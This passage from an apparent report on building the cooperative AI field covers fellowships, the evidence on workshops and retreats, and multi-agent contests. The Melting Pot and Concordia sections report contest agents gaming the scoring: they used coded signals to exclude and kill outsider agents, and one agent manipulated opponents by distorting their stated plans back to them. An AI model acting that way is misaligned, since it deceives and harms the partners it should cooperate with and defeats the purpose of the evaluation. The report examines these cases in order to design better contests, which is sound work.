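These figures are optimistic because a proper analysis also has to estimate how outcomes change with the score on each side of the cutoff, which takes more people. Adding more rejected applicants helps only a little. With 140, the margin of error falls from 36 points to about 25, and most would be too far below the cutoff for a fair comparison. CAIF has also replaced stipends with smaller benefits, whose effects are probably smaller and so harder to detect.

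Pooling data with other programmes is more promising. If MATS, the Cape Town organisers and several funders of AI safety doctorates recorded scores and outcomes in the same way, they could collect data on a few hundred applicants who narrowly won a place within a few years. The result would be an average across different fellowships, but that would be better than no result. CAIF could also draw lots among applicants whom reviewers rate about equally, as some funders already do. If it chose eight fellows outright and drew the other six from 18 close candidates, the six and the remaining 12 would differ only by chance. This sample would be small, but it would grow every year.

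CAIF could also use the same list to help near-misses. Bol and colleagues suggested telling them how close they came, which costs nothing and might stop good people giving up. The FNR, Luxembourg's national research fund, studied 1,263 of its own applications and also recommended giving near-misses feedback and mentoring. Helping them would shrink the difference CAIF was trying to measure, but with so few fellows, CAIF would lose little information and might gain several researchers.

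### Paying people who would have come anyway

The gains in the NSF study look expensive. In 2021 the award was worth $138,000 over three years. If it raises the chance of finishing a doctorate by 2.5 percentage points, the NSF must fund 40 awards, at about $5.5 million, to get one extra doctorate. An extra person in an academic research post, where the gain was 4.3 points, costs about $3.2 million. These figures overstate the cost to society, because most runners-up had paid work as research or teaching assistants, and a student with an award leaves that money for somebody else. They also leave out the additional papers. Still, an excellent student's career may depend little on one particular award.

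CAIF also risks funding students who would have carried on without its help, because it asks for academic excellence and a clear commitment to the field, and students with both are the most likely to find other support. Its move away from stipends limits the waste, since a conference budget costs far less than a salary, but reserving the stipends for the top 1 per cent increases it. The top-up formula takes account of a Scholar's other income, so a Scholar with an NSF fellowship, which pays $37,000 a year, would receive only $3,000 from CAIF. That amount is unlikely to affect whether the Scholar stays in the field, and a slightly weaker applicant with no funding may need the money more.

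A better rule would be to rank applicants on quality, then cover living costs for those above a high standard who could not otherwise do the work. One Future of Life Institute fellowship already requires students who have started a doctorate to show that they would not otherwise have funding for the subject. Applicants have a reason to exaggerate their need, but CAIF already asks universities to confirm what a student receives.

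The case for stipends is also stronger when other funders are cutting back, because a CAIF stipend is then more likely to change someone's career than when several funders are competing for the same students. According to UT Austin's *NSF Graduate Research Fellowships and Honorable Mentions Awarded to 38* (2025), the NSF awarded about half as many fellowships in 2025 as in earlier years. The Future of Life Institute took no new applications for its fellowships in autumn 2026 while it reconsidered the programme. However, CAIF was cutting its own stipends over the same period.

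### Training more people than there are posts

A professor who supervises a dozen doctoral students over a career leaves only one vacancy on retiring, so most of those students must work elsewhere unless the field is growing quickly. At 15 fellows a year, CAIF would support 150 doctoral students in a decade, not counting the many others its grantees train. If about half of the 150 found academic posts, as Manne's law and economics fellows did, they would fill more than 70.

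The evidence on fellowships is not very reassuring on this point. The NSF award led more people to take temporary postdoctoral posts but did not detectably increase the number whose first job was on the tenure track, partly because scientists in many subjects take a permanent post only after a postdoctoral one. In the Dutch competition, more of the winners became professors, but they may have taken posts that applicants who narrowly lost would otherwise have held.

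People who understand AI agents can find well-paid work in companies, so the main danger is that the field loses them to jobs that have nothing to do with cooperation. Some will still contribute to the field from outside universities. Caspar Oesterheld, Conitzer's co-author, now works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and taught at the 2026 summer school on how agents can settle on one of several possible agreements. CAIF should decide in advance whether such a career counts as success, because otherwise it will be tempted to count every fellow with an interesting job.

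A funder should ask likely employers how many people they expect to hire before it enlarges a programme. The Cape Town organisers pointed to growing demand for AI safety researchers at three South African universities, which is a good start but doesn't show that there is money for salaries. The first selection criteria for CAIF's PhD fellowship included an applicant's career aspirations and potential for research after the doctorate. The second version mentioned neither, although both matter more when jobs are scarce.

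CAIF could also move some money from the beginning of training to the end. The fall in its maximum stipend bill, about $520,000 a year, would pay for five concurrent postdoctoral posts like the one it funded at Oxford. The best recipients would be universities willing to promise the researcher a permanent job if they do well.

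## Workshops, conferences and retreats

Grants and fellowships leave a young field's researchers spread across dozens of universities and companies, often unaware of who else is working on their problem. At a meeting, an economist who studies bargaining may learn that a nearby robotics group is training machines to bargain, and the two may write a paper together. Researchers may also discover that they use the same words differently. Game theorists use "commitment" to mean a move that rules out later choices, while researchers in multi-agent systems often use it to mean an intention that an agent will not drop without good reason. A young researcher can also list an invited talk on a CV, which may lead a hiring committee to take the subject more seriously.

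### Choosing a kind of meeting

The entries in the table are typical rather than exact.

| Kind of meeting | Reach | Cost to the funder | Prestige |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workshop inside a large conference | Up to a few hundred people, including curious outsiders | Low, because the host supplies rooms and an audience | Borrowed from the host, though workshop papers count for little in hiring |
| Stand-alone conference | A few hundred people, most of them already committed | High, with a venue, reviewers and permanent staff to organise | Takes years to earn, but papers can then count as full publications |
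| Closed retreat | 20 to 60 invited people | High per person, moderate in total | High among insiders, almost invisible to others |
| Online seminar | Anybody, at any time if there is a recording | Little beyond staff time | Depends on the speaker |

Workshops are the cheapest way to meet people from outside the field, but organisers usually have to compete for a place in the conference programme every year. Retreats give people time to talk through half-formed ideas, which they may not want to do in front of strangers. Seminars spread knowledge well, but listeners rarely get to know one another.

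### What cooperative AI has tried

The Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) at first planned to rely on workshops, and said on its website that it intended to keep organising them at the AI conferences NeurIPS, IJCAI, AAAI and AAMAS. After the founding workshop of 2020, another took place online on 14 December 2021. According to CAIF's *Cooperative AI Workshops* (2021), the organisers accepted 35 papers, invited six speakers and offered newer doctoral students a senior mentor to comment on their drafts. Authors could still submit their papers to a journal or another conference afterwards.

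Those papers are the workshop's clearest product, although most of the research presumably predated it. In one, Julian Stastny and five co-authors, including Dafoe and Clifton, described "normative disagreement", in which agents that are willing to cooperate fail to do so because they disagree about what is fair. Two of the invited speakers, Procaccia and Sadigh, later received CAIF grants, but both were already prominent, so CAIF might well have found them without a workshop.

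The Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) lists no workshop at NeurIPS after 2021 on its *Events* page, and none at the other three conferences. It ran contests at NeurIPS in 2023 and 2024 instead, and has since held smaller events alongside other organisations' meetings. In 2026 it co-hosted an informal gathering at ICLR, one of the main machine-learning conferences. CAIF's *Cooperative AI at the Athens Roundtable 2025* (2025) describes a reception it gave at the House of Lords for the speakers at another organisation's policy conference. Such a reception costs little and introduces a small charity to people unlikely to attend a technical workshop.

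The Cooperative AI Foundation lists seven online seminars between January and May 2022, none for the next three years, and 15 between June 2025 and November 2026. Recordings are on YouTube and serve as free teaching material. It is hard to tell whether the seminars led any listener to change research topic.

The Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) held a retreat in Santa Cruz, California, in June 2024, alongside that year's summer school, so senior researchers could teach and attend the retreat on one trip. CAIF's *Cooperative AI and Governance* (2024) records some of the discussions. Participants wanted evaluators to test several agents together instead of one at a time, and thought regulators would need ways to identify agents and track what they do. They also discussed an AI mediator that each side in a negotiation could privately tell about a compromise it was afraid to offer openly. The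 mediator would erase the two positions if they did not overlap. The 2026 joint funding call included both multi-agent testing and agent identification. The retreat may have influenced that call, but the participants may also have already held these views.

The 2025 theme was how AI could help humans cooperate. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *AI-Facilitated Human Cooperation* (2025), participants recommended starting with low-stakes public decisions, running trials in places such as Taiwan and Estonia, and using open-source tools in government. On 5 July 2026, CAIF and the Foresight Institute held a one-day workshop on the same subject in Seoul, alongside ICML, another large machine-learning conference. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Supercooperation* (2026) reports a poll in which 57 participants voted on 33 statements. The most widely shared view was that most current AI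 tools for cooperation will fail under real political incentives. The joint funding call, still open at the time, excluded such tools, so anyone who left the workshop planning to build one would have had to find money elsewhere.

### Why exit surveys mislead

Tilli reported that most participants at the Santa Cruz retreat said it had led to new collaborations. A randomised trial of a similar event shows why funders should treat such answers cautiously. In *A randomized controlled trial of a team science intervention*, Hawk, Murphy and colleagues (2023) selected 95 early-career medical researchers and assigned about half to a five-day residential workshop, where they formed teams and wrote research proposals, while the rest carried on as usual.

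Workshop participants formed 12 teams, and 77 per cent of those who answered a survey on the last day agreed that the workshop had met its goal of creating new collaborations. Their ratings fell over the following year. Hawk and colleagues counted co-authors on papers published up to 21 months later and found that the number had grown by about as much in the control group as in the workshop group. The workshop group reported submitting more grant applications, but that result depends on counting people who did not answer as having submitted none, and more of the control group did not answer. The trial was too small to rule out a modest benefit.

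Organisers can at least follow up with participants later. *Two Years of Public AI*, a review by Aspen Digital, which also runs meetings, recommends doing so after three to six months. CAIF could also search for joint papers and grant applications two years after each retreat, which would take an assistant a day or two.

### Three studies of who works with whom

The best experiment is *A Field Experiment on Search Costs and the Formation of Scientific Collaborations*, by Boudreau, Brady and colleagues. It took place at Harvard Medical School, which offered up to $800,000 in small grants for new uses of medical imaging. Applicants had to attend one of three evening events. The researchers randomly assigned the 402 participants to 12 rooms, where they spent 90 minutes looking at one another's posters. Applications were due about five weeks later.

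Among people who attended on the same night, 0.28 per cent of pairs in the same room applied for a grant together, compared with 0.16 per cent of pairs in different rooms. The increase is 75 per cent, but that means 19 pairs rather than the roughly 11 expected otherwise. Boudreau and colleagues give a 95 per cent confidence interval of 4 to 112 per cent. The standard error in their main results implies a wider interval, from slightly below zero to about 160 per cent, so the true effect could be very small.

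Nearly all of the increase came from pairs who already worked in the same clinical area. The article's percentages imply that 11 of about 820 such pairs applied together after sharing a room, compared with 9 of about 2,400 in different rooms. For pairs from different areas, the rate was about 0.14 per cent whether or not they had shared a room. These numbers are very small, but they are discouraging for a funder who hopes one evening will bring distant disciplines together. Reviewers scored applications from same-room pairs no higher than the others.

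The second study, *Lost in the Storm* by Campos, Leon and McQuillin, uses the cancellation of the American Political Science Association's annual meeting in August 2012. The association called it off less than 48 hours before it was due to start because Hurricane Isaac was approaching New Orleans. The programme was already public, so the researchers knew who would have taken part. They measured how often participants in the association's 2009 to 2012 meetings later wrote papers together, and did the same for a similar Midwestern meeting that went ahead every year. They then subtracted the change for the Midwestern meeting from the change for the association's meeting, to remove the effect of anything that influenced political science as a whole.

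Their data covered 17,467 academics and about 86 million possible pairs. The cancellation made participants 16 per cent less likely to write a paper together, and the loss was in collaborations between different institutions. According to Times Higher Education's *Lost in the storm*, the researchers expected 624 joint papers and found 548, which is 76 fewer. The joint papers were published in journals ranked, on average, five places lower than those by people whose conference had taken place. The association's job market was also cancelled, which may explain part of the result. Some political scientists who missed a collaborator in New Orleans may have found another at home, so the discipline as a whole probably lost fewer than 76 papers.

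Chai and Freeman (2019), in *Temporary Colocation and Collaborative Discovery*, studied meetings much closer in size to a retreat. At a Gordon Research Conference, 80 to 150 scientists spend a week at a remote site, attend every talk together and have time in the afternoons to talk informally. Attending costs about $1,000, including meals and a room. Chai and Freeman compared 1,254 people who attended 15 biology conferences between 1992 and 1995 with similar researchers who did not. Collaborations with other attendees rose by 9.4 per cent among people who had never worked with anyone there, and by 19.5 per cent among those who had. Junior researchers gained more than senior ones.

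This is the weakest of the three designs, because people choose to attend and organisers choose whom to accept. Some attendees might have worked together anyway. Chai and Freeman had hoped to compare attendees with people who were accepted and did not attend, but the organisers' privacy concerns prevented it.

### New pairs and the growth of a topic

All three studies measure whether people at the same meeting later work together, not whether more people take up a topic. If Conitzer and Foerster, who already work on cooperative AI, met at a retreat and wrote a paper, the field would gain a collaboration but no new researchers, and each might have written a different paper on the subject anyway. The field grows when at least one member of a new pair would otherwise have worked on something else. The Harvard experiment suggests that short meetings are least likely to create pairs of this kind.

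Studies of how ideas spread come closer to measuring growth. Misha Teplitskiy and colleagues estimated how much conferences spread knowledge by using timetable clashes, which stop people hearing some of the talks that interest them. They found a substantial effect, according to iSchools' *Knowledge Diffusion at Academic Conferences*. *The Effect of Temporary Colocation on Knowledge Flows* found that scientists who served together on an NIH grant review panel cited each other more for up to ten years. Leon and McQuillin had earlier found that papers due to be presented at the cancelled political science meeting became less likely to be cited. But citing a paper takes much less effort than changing topic, and many of the people who cite a paper already work on its subject.

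Case histories are more encouraging about growth, but less reliable. For five summers from 2013, the biophysicist Michael Rosen led a residential programme at Woods Hole, Massachusetts, on the droplets that organise material inside cells without a surrounding membrane. His university, UT Southwestern, credits the programme with at least a dozen papers and with helping to define a new area of research. According to the Marine Biological Laboratory's *Reflecting on a Super-Productive Summer with the 'Chromatin Consortium'*, scientists had first observed the phenomenon during a course there in 2008. The programme therefore started from a striking discovery that would have attracted researchers anyway. It also brought people back to do experiments together, which few retreats attempt.

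### What a 60-person retreat should yield

The expected number of extra collaborations at a meeting of *n* people is

extra pairs = *n*(*n* − 1)/2 × *p* × *r*

where *p* is the chance that a pair would have collaborated anyway and *r* is the proportional increase from meeting. Sixty people make 60 × 59/2 = 1,770 pairs. With the Harvard figures, *p* is 0.0016 and *r* is 0.75, so the retreat should produce 1,770 × 0.0016 × 0.75, or about two extra pairs. The wider confidence interval gives a range from none to between four and five.

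Several days together should achieve more than 90 minutes, but the Harvard researchers had a grant to apply for within weeks, and most retreats offer no such opportunity. As a rough check, the programme of the cancelled meeting in the hurricane study named 4,203 people, so the 76 missing papers come to one for every 55 participants, or about one for a group of 60.

The mix of people also matters. Suppose the 60 consist of 15 each from computer science, economics, psychology and law, so that 420 of the 1,770 pairs share a discipline. At Harvard, sharing a room raised the collaboration rate by roughly one percentage point for pairs from similar clinical areas. If disciplines worked the same way, the retreat would produce about four extra collaborations, all within disciplines. That is more than the simple estimate predicts, but the funder mixed the group to create collaborations across disciplines.

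If travel, food and rooms cost $2,500 a person, the retreat costs $150,000, or about $70,000 for each of the two extra pairs. That is roughly a third of CAIF's median grant, and it pays for no research. The figure also leaves out several days of 60 researchers' time. A retreat therefore needs another justification, such as settling an agenda or helping the funder find people to support. The estimate also gives reason to read exit surveys cautiously. If 31 of the 60 said that the retreat had seeded a collaboration, that would imply the beginnings of at least 16 collaborating pairs, several times the number expected from the evidence.

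A funder can improve these odds by arranging who meets whom and offering them money to work together. The Research Corporation for Science Advancement, an American charity, does both at its Scialog conferences, where scientists compete for grants to start new projects. An algorithm puts them in groups of three or four who do not already know one another. The charity's *The Science of Scialog* (2022) reports that members of the same small group were ten times as likely to write a proposal together. *Catalyzing collaborations* (Zajdela, Huynh and colleagues, 2021) also found that these assigned conversations help predict who forms a team. The charity's own staff took part in that research, and a proposal written to win money may not lead to lasting work. Still, CAIF could copy the method cheaply by setting aside a few grants of $20,000 for pairs who first met at a retreat.

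### The same people every year

Organisers tend to invite people they know, and people who enjoyed last year's retreat tend to accept. If 50 of the 60 participants are returning, only 545 of the 1,770 possible pairs are new. Chai and Freeman's results suggest that such reunions have some value, because people who had already worked together collaborated more after meeting again. Campos and colleagues found that conferences made co-author networks less cliquish, but the conferences they studied drew thousands of people. A small annual retreat could easily make those networks more cliquish.

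CAIF's first seminars drew on a narrow circle. Each of the seven in 2022 had a speaker who was, or later became, a CAIF trustee, adviser or grant recipient. That is understandable for a new charity asking for favours, and CAIF may have first noticed some of these people through the seminars. The later series is more open, with speakers from Chicago, Singapore and Amsterdam, although at least five of the 15 talks featured CAIF's own staff or PhD fellows. Retreats could widen the circle by reserving a third of their places for people who have never attended a CAIF event, and by letting researchers outside the usual circle nominate some of them.

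### A separate venue

A stand-alone conference gives a field its own reviewers, who understand the work and do not judge it by its scores on unrelated benchmarks. But it can also leave researchers talking mainly to one another. Researchers in multi-agent systems have had their own conference, AAMAS, since 2002, yet in 2020 Dafoe and colleagues found that machine learning researchers paid little attention to problems of cooperation. Separate meetings are only one possible reason. Publishing at a separate conference also hurts young researchers' job prospects if hiring committees in computer science give more credit for a paper at NeurIPS than for one at a conference they have never heard of.

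A new conference need not isolate a field. LeCun and Bengio founded ICLR for deep learning in 2013, and it soon drew researchers from across machine learning. Deep learning's ImageNet victory the year before had given them a reason to attend. Cooperative AI has had no comparable result, so CAIF was probably right not to start a conference.

CAIF has less reason to avoid holding workshops at large conferences such as NeurIPS and ICML. Other groups hold workshops regularly. EDAI (2025), a workshop on social and cooperative AI, met in Bologna after meeting in Kraków and Santiago de Compostela in the previous two years. It aims to connect researchers who study single agents with those who study many. An annual proposal to NeurIPS or ICML would take CAIF's staff perhaps a few weeks. In years when the proposal was accepted, the workshop would introduce cooperative AI to machine-learning researchers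 who had come to the conference for something else.

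## Benchmarks and contests

A benchmark can settle which of two methods works better, something workshops and retreats rarely do. Everyone attempts the same task under the same scoring rule, so researchers can agree that a result is an improvement without sharing a theory. Newcomers do not have to invent a problem or collect data, and researchers in different places can compare scores directly. A contest adds a deadline, an audience and usually a prize.

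### Speech recognition and ImageNet

The usual model is the common task method, which DARPA, the American military's research agency, developed for speech recognition in the 1980s. Koch and Peterson recount its history in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (2024). In 1969 John Pierce of Bell Labs compared the attraction of speech recognition to that of schemes for "turning water into gasoline", and funders largely avoided the subject for most of the next fifteen years. In 1985 Allen Sears, a DARPA manager, proposed to tell real progress from hype by having teams compete to transcribe recordings they had not heard before. The most accurate team would win the grant, and all the teams would have to share their methods.

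His colleague Charles Wayne ran the first contest in 1987, with two entries. Carnegie Mellon University's program used hand-written rules, while the program from the company BBN used a statistical model that learned from examples which words a sound most probably stood for. Linguists had derided such models as "dumb engineering", but the statistical program won narrowly, and it won easily the next year against more entries. The results settled a dispute that years of argument had not, even though the scoring was crude and counted a mistake in "the" the same as a mistake in "not".

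In *50 years of data science*, the statistician David Donoho (2017) lists three ingredients of the method: public training data, competitors with the same task, and a referee who keeps the test data secret and reports each score automatically. He calls the method part of the "secret sauce" of machine learning. The automatic score let researchers try a small change, see at once whether it helped, and try another. *Emerging trends*, Kenneth Church's tribute to Wayne, records that the exchange of methods and results became so valuable that many groups took part without any DARPA money, a benefit that matters more to a field-builder than quick feedback.

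In 2012, Hinton's group won the ImageNet image-recognition contest with an error rate more than ten percentage points below the runner-up's. Koch and Peterson point out that the winning design was nearly identical to a network from 1989, only much larger. The result persuaded specialists because it came from a test they already trusted.

The benchmarks plausibly helped researchers recognise better methods sooner. Neither case proves that the benchmark caused the progress, though, because computers were also becoming faster and data more plentiful.

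### Why cooperation is hard to score

The result of a negotiation depends on the other party, while a transcription is right or wrong no matter who else enters the contest. Suppose two agents play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. In each round, they each get 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both betray. If only one betrays, it gets 5 and its partner gets nothing. The table gives the total scores of an agent that always betrays and one that plays tit for tat, which means cooperating at first and then copying the partner's last move.

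| Partner | Score of the agent that always betrays | Score of tit for tat |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 50 | 30 |
| Cooperates until betrayed once, then always betrays | 14 | 30 |
| Always betrays | 10 | 9 |

If the organisers use one partner of each kind, the betrayer wins with an average of 24.7 points to tit for tat's 23. If they add a second partner of the retaliating kind, tit for tat wins with 24.75 to 22, although neither agent has changed. The organisers' choice of partners partly determines the winner, so they need a wide range of partners and a good reason for the mix.

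Benchmarks also need to test agents with partners they have never encountered. Agents that train together can learn habits that work only with one another, as the two ambulance drivers in Hammond and colleagues' experiment did. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) warns that without such a test, researchers may think they have made progress when their agents have merely become "increasingly overfit to one another's behavior".

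### Melting Pot, 2023

Joel Leibo and his colleagues at DeepMind built Melting Pot to provide this test. It is a set of simple two-dimensional video games in which agents see only the part of the map near them. Each test scenario combines a game with a group of unfamiliar partners that the designers have trained to behave in a particular way, such as cleaning only when others clean. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) describes about 85 scenarios, and the collection has since grown to more than 250.

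CAIF gave Dylan Hadfield-Menell of MIT $134,175 to run a contest with it at NeurIPS 2023. Trivedi, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Melting Pot Contest*, explain that the organisers chose four games that call for different kinds of cooperation:

- In Clean Up, seven players pick apples, which stop growing if nobody cleans the river. Cleaning takes time away from picking.
- In Allelopathic Harvest, 16 players plant berries. The berries ripen faster if most people plant the same colour, but players disagree about which colour is best.
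- In Territory: Rooms, nine players claim walls that earn them points, and can attack one another.
- In Prisoner's Dilemma in the Matrix, eight players move around collecting tokens for cooperation or betrayal, then play those choices when they meet.

Each team submitted agents for all four games. These agents were the majority in some scenarios, joined by a few unfamiliar agents, and the minority in others, where the unfamiliar agents had their own conventions. For example, an agent that joins a group whose members take turns cleaning the river benefits from noticing whose turn it is. Teams practised on 22 public scenarios, and the organisers ranked them on 51 others.

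For ten days before the final, teams received scores on 12 of the 51 secret scenarios, almost a quarter of the final test. They could adjust their agents in response, but they never saw the partners' code.

CAIF counted 672 submissions from 117 teams, which competed for $10,000 in prizes. Its grant came to about $1,150 per team, or $200 per submission. Many teams dropped out or never produced a working entry. Trivedi and colleagues report that 73 teams submitted agents in the practice phase and 23 reached the final, so the grant came to about $5,800 per finalist. These figures leave out DeepMind's earlier work on the software and up to $50,000 of computing that the sponsors offered to teams that could not afford it. Even so, the contest cost CAIF less than its median research grant, and few other ways of funding a field reach a hundred teams for that amount.

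Eight of the 23 finalists beat the best score that DeepMind's own methods had previously achieved. The winning team, Marlshmallows, wrote a separate set of fixed rules for each game instead of training an agent. According to the *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report*, its agents began Territory: Rooms by turning and firing in a set sequence, which served as a password. They treated any neighbour that did not perform the sequence as an outsider and tried to get it within firing range. In Clean Up, they lined up along the west wall. After 35 steps, the two nearest the water became cleaners and the rest picked apples.

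This was clever programming, but it was not what the organisers meant by cooperating with strangers. The scoring rule encouraged it. A team's score in a scenario was the average reward of its own agents:

score = (*R*₁ + *R*₂ + … + *Rₘ*) / *m*

where *m* is the number of the team's agents and *Rᵢ* is the reward of agent *i*. The strangers' rewards do not appear. Suppose three players share a territory worth 90 points, and two of them belong to the same team. If all three share equally, the team scores 30. If the two teammates eliminate the stranger and divide the land, the team scores 45. Trivedi and colleagues found a recording of almost exactly this, in which two agents killed the only outsider and then shared the territory. Teams with high scores often left the organisers' agents badly off, especially teams that used fixed rules.

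Trivedi and colleagues drew three lessons. They had not expected anyone to write rules that exploited the difference between teammates and strangers. They should have ranked teams on each game separately, because the top two teams did very well in some games and badly in others. They also should have used several measures of social welfare. A measure of how the strangers fared, or of the worst-off player's reward, would have revealed the murder in the example, but the total score would not, because it is 90 either way.

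Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the high score*, re-examined the entries to see whether the best scorers were also the best cooperators. The organisers had labelled each scenario with the social skills it demanded, such as reciprocity or following a convention. Tešić and colleagues used seven of these labels and modelled an entry's expected score in a scenario as a product of seven numbers, one for each skill. Where the scenario demands skill *j*, the number is θ*ⱼ*, the entry's ability at that skill. Where it does not, the number is ρ, the entry's general level of success when no such skill is needed. In a scenario that demands two skills, the expected score is

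θ₁ × θ₂ × ρ⁵

The highest-scoring entries had clearly higher values of ρ, so they did best where cooperation was not required. Some lower-scoring entries were better at reciprocity and following conventions. The model predicted the scores of several entries poorly, and some skills were needed in only a few scenarios, so any one team's profile is uncertain. The overall pattern matches what the organisers saw in their recordings.

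### Concordia, 2024

CAIF and DeepMind's next contest, again at NeurIPS, used language instead of video games. It used Concordia, software that works like a tabletop role-playing game. Agents write what they want to do in ordinary sentences, and a language model acting as game master works out what happens. CAIF's *Concordia Contest* states that the main goal was to build a community of researchers interested in cooperation between language models, and that finding better agents was secondary.

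The contest drew 197 participants, who made 878 submission attempts, and 25 teams entered the final evaluation. All entrants had to use the same small language model, Google's Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, so a team with more money could not win by renting a better one. Entrants wrote only the code around the model, which could store memories, do calculations or break a decision into steps. The organisers also limited how often an agent could consult the model, and entrants received $33,000 worth of computing. Even so, 14 of the 20 final teams that answered a survey felt held back by a lack of computing power.

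*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes the five environments. Merchants haggle over fruit. Workers decide whether to strike for higher pay or keep working and earn that day's wage. Friends try to meet at the same pub although they prefer different ones. Village elders negotiate an alliance against raiders and must also satisfy their own villagers. Contestants in a reality show play a series of short games, including the prisoner's dilemma, and can talk between rounds. For the final, the organisers changed the time, place and number of players, and added partners that entrants had not seen.

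In the first stage of the final, each entry played 14 new scenarios with partners supplied by the organisers. The organisers then ranked the entries by Elo rating, a system from chess in which a player's rating rises when it does better than a rival. In the second stage, the five best entries and a simple baseline agent played one another.

The rankings changed a great deal between the two stages. Megamind, from the team In2AI, led the first stage with a rating of 1588 but came last of the six in the second, below the baseline. Three other ways of combining the results put it fourth, so its last place is partly an effect of the rating system, but by every method it fell well behind. The overall winner, by Taehun Cha, a doctoral student at Korea University, had placed fourth in the first stage. He had designed his agent to look for common ground among the other players while still taking its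 own expected profit into account. Evidently, an agent that does well with the organisers' partners may do badly with strong rivals, which is the problem the prisoner's dilemma table illustrates.

Scores were low, averaging 0.426 on a scale where 1 is the best possible result in each scenario. CAIF announced that 15 entries had beaten its best baseline, but Smith and colleagues found that only five had done so by a margin that chance would not easily explain. Scenarios that called for persuasion, negotiation or coordination reduced the average agent's score by 10 to 20 percentage points each. Several entrants said their agents had done much better on the practice scenarios. These results come from a small 2024 model and don't show what current models can do.

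The best agents differed from the baseline mainly in their ability to persuade. This should worry a funder that wants differential progress, because it could not tell from the score whether persuasion had led to a fair deal or a bad one.

Concordia looks more successful at reaching new people. Second place went to an independent researcher and third to someone at a small company. The results paper names more than 60 contestants alongside established figures such as Peter Stone, who had spoken at the field's first workshop, and this gives newcomers a publication to put on a CV. In the survey, programming skill correlated with a high rank much more strongly than machine learning experience did, and people who knew more game theory did slightly worse. With so few teams, this is only a hint, but a contest may attract good programmers without attracting people who want to study cooperation.

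### Why a ranking can reward spite

One entrant in the Concordia contest described an agent that manipulated its opponents by repeating their stated plans back to them in altered form. The entrant called the contest "a zero-sum competitive environment". The organisers had designed the scenarios so that everybody could gain, but the ranking was zero-sum, because one entrant could move up only if another moved down.

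Since the political scientist Robert Axelrod's prisoner's dilemma tournaments, which tit for tat won, organisers have usually had every entrant play every other and ranked them by total score. An entrant in such a tournament can improve its rank by lowering a rival's score, even if it loses some points itself. Caspar Oesterheld described this problem in 2026 in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives*.

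Suppose four agents, A, B, C and D, play one another once. When A plays B, A gets 30 points and B gets 35. Each of them gets 35 from each of its other two matches, so A finishes with 100 points and B wins with 105. Now suppose that during their match A can give up 1 point to destroy 10 of B's.

| Agent | Total if A plays normally | Total if A harms B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 99 |
| B | 105 | 95 |
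| C | 80 | 80 |
| D | 75 | 75 |
| All four | 360 | 349 |

If the organisers paid a dollar for each point, A would lose a dollar by doing this and would have no reason to. Under a ranking, the same action moves A from second place to first, so A wins a cooperation contest by making the group as a whole lose 11 points.

Oesterheld considers paying contestants per point the most principled scheme, but impractical. It pays people just for entering, and charging an entry fee to prevent this might bring the contest under gambling law. Most of the reward is also prestige, which organisers cannot award per point.

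His solution is to split the entrants into two groups at random. Each agent plays only against the other group, and the organisers rank it only within its own. If A and C are in one group and B and D are in the other, C gets 25 points from each of its matches with B and D, so A wins its group with 65 points to C's 50. If A harms B, A's score falls to 64 and C's stays the same. A gains nothing from this because B is ranked only against D, and in a closer group the lost point could drop A from first place.

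The first drawback is that the tournament yields less information about each agent. In an ordinary tournament with 40 entrants, each agent meets 39 opponents. If the entrants are split into two equal groups and each agent plays only the other group, it meets 20. (Oesterheld's post gives 19, but each agent can play all 20 members of the other group.) If the opponents are a random sample of possible partners, the margin of error on each agent's average score is about 40 per cent larger, a factor of √(39/20). The split also reduces the number of pairings from 780 to 400. The organisers can use the computing this saves to repeat matches, but playing the same opponent twice is less informative than playing a new one.

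The method also produces two winners, and outsiders will want to know which is better. If the organisers publish the agents, anyone can run a full tournament and rank all the entrants together, and even if they publish only the scores, anyone can compare the two groups. Entrants who expect this and care about the unofficial ranking have a reason to be spiteful again. Organisers could publish only the order within each group, but readers couldn't then tell a close second from a distant one. Withholding the agents would also conflict with the common task method, which worked partly because everyone shared their methods. Since most unofficial rankings would attract little attention, publishing everything seems better.

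Organisers can recover the lost information by adding opponents they have built themselves, since nobody gains prestige by beating them. Twenty of these would bring the total in the example back to 40. Drawing new groups several times and averaging the results would not help, because A's attack on B in the first draw would lower B's average, and B might be A's rival in the combined ranking.

How much spite matters depends on the contest. Oesterheld thinks it was a minor problem in simple prisoner's dilemma tournaments, which offer few ways to hurt an opponent without losing many points oneself. It matters more when the game is richer and there are fewer entrants. With only two serious contenders, each gains by lowering the other's score. Melting Pot's entrants never met one another, so the harm their agents did had a different cause. In Concordia the danger was greatest in the second stage,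 which ranked five finalists on matches among themselves. Five is too few to divide sensibly, so the organisers would have done better to test the finalists with more partners that the organisers supplied.

Another limitation of Oesterheld's method is that it makes an agent indifferent to its partner's score, which is better than hostile but not cooperative. If organisers want agents that help their partners, they have to include the partners' outcomes in the scoring, as Trivedi and colleagues concluded for other reasons.

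### Tuning to the test

Entrants in both contests adapted their agents to the practice scenarios. Benchmarks of all kinds draw the same complaint, that people competing for a score learn the quirks of the test and the score stops measuring the skill.

Moritz Hardt offers the best reply to these criticisms in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. He accepts nearly all of them but argues that benchmarks have worked anyway because the ranking of models holds even when their scores change. Researchers built a dataset called ImageNot, which matched ImageNet in size but was otherwise as different as they could make it, and trained the important ImageNet designs on it from scratch. The accuracy figures changed, but the order of the designs stayed the same. A funder can therefore learn from an overused test which method is better,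 but not how well that method will work elsewhere.

Hardt thinks this defence is weaker for language models. Nobody outside the developer knows what data a model was trained on, so one model may score higher only because its training prepared it better for the test. He suggests training every model on the same practice data before testing it. Benchmarks that combine many tasks have a further weakness, because adding a few poor models to the ranking can change the order of the top ones.

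The defence is weaker still for cooperation, because in Concordia the ranking itself changed when the partners did. Organisers can respond by keeping more of the test secret and by varying the partners much more between practice and the final. They can also check whether the order of the leading entries stays the same when they remove any one type of partner. If the order changes, they should announce separate winners for different skills instead of one overall winner.

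### Stronger models

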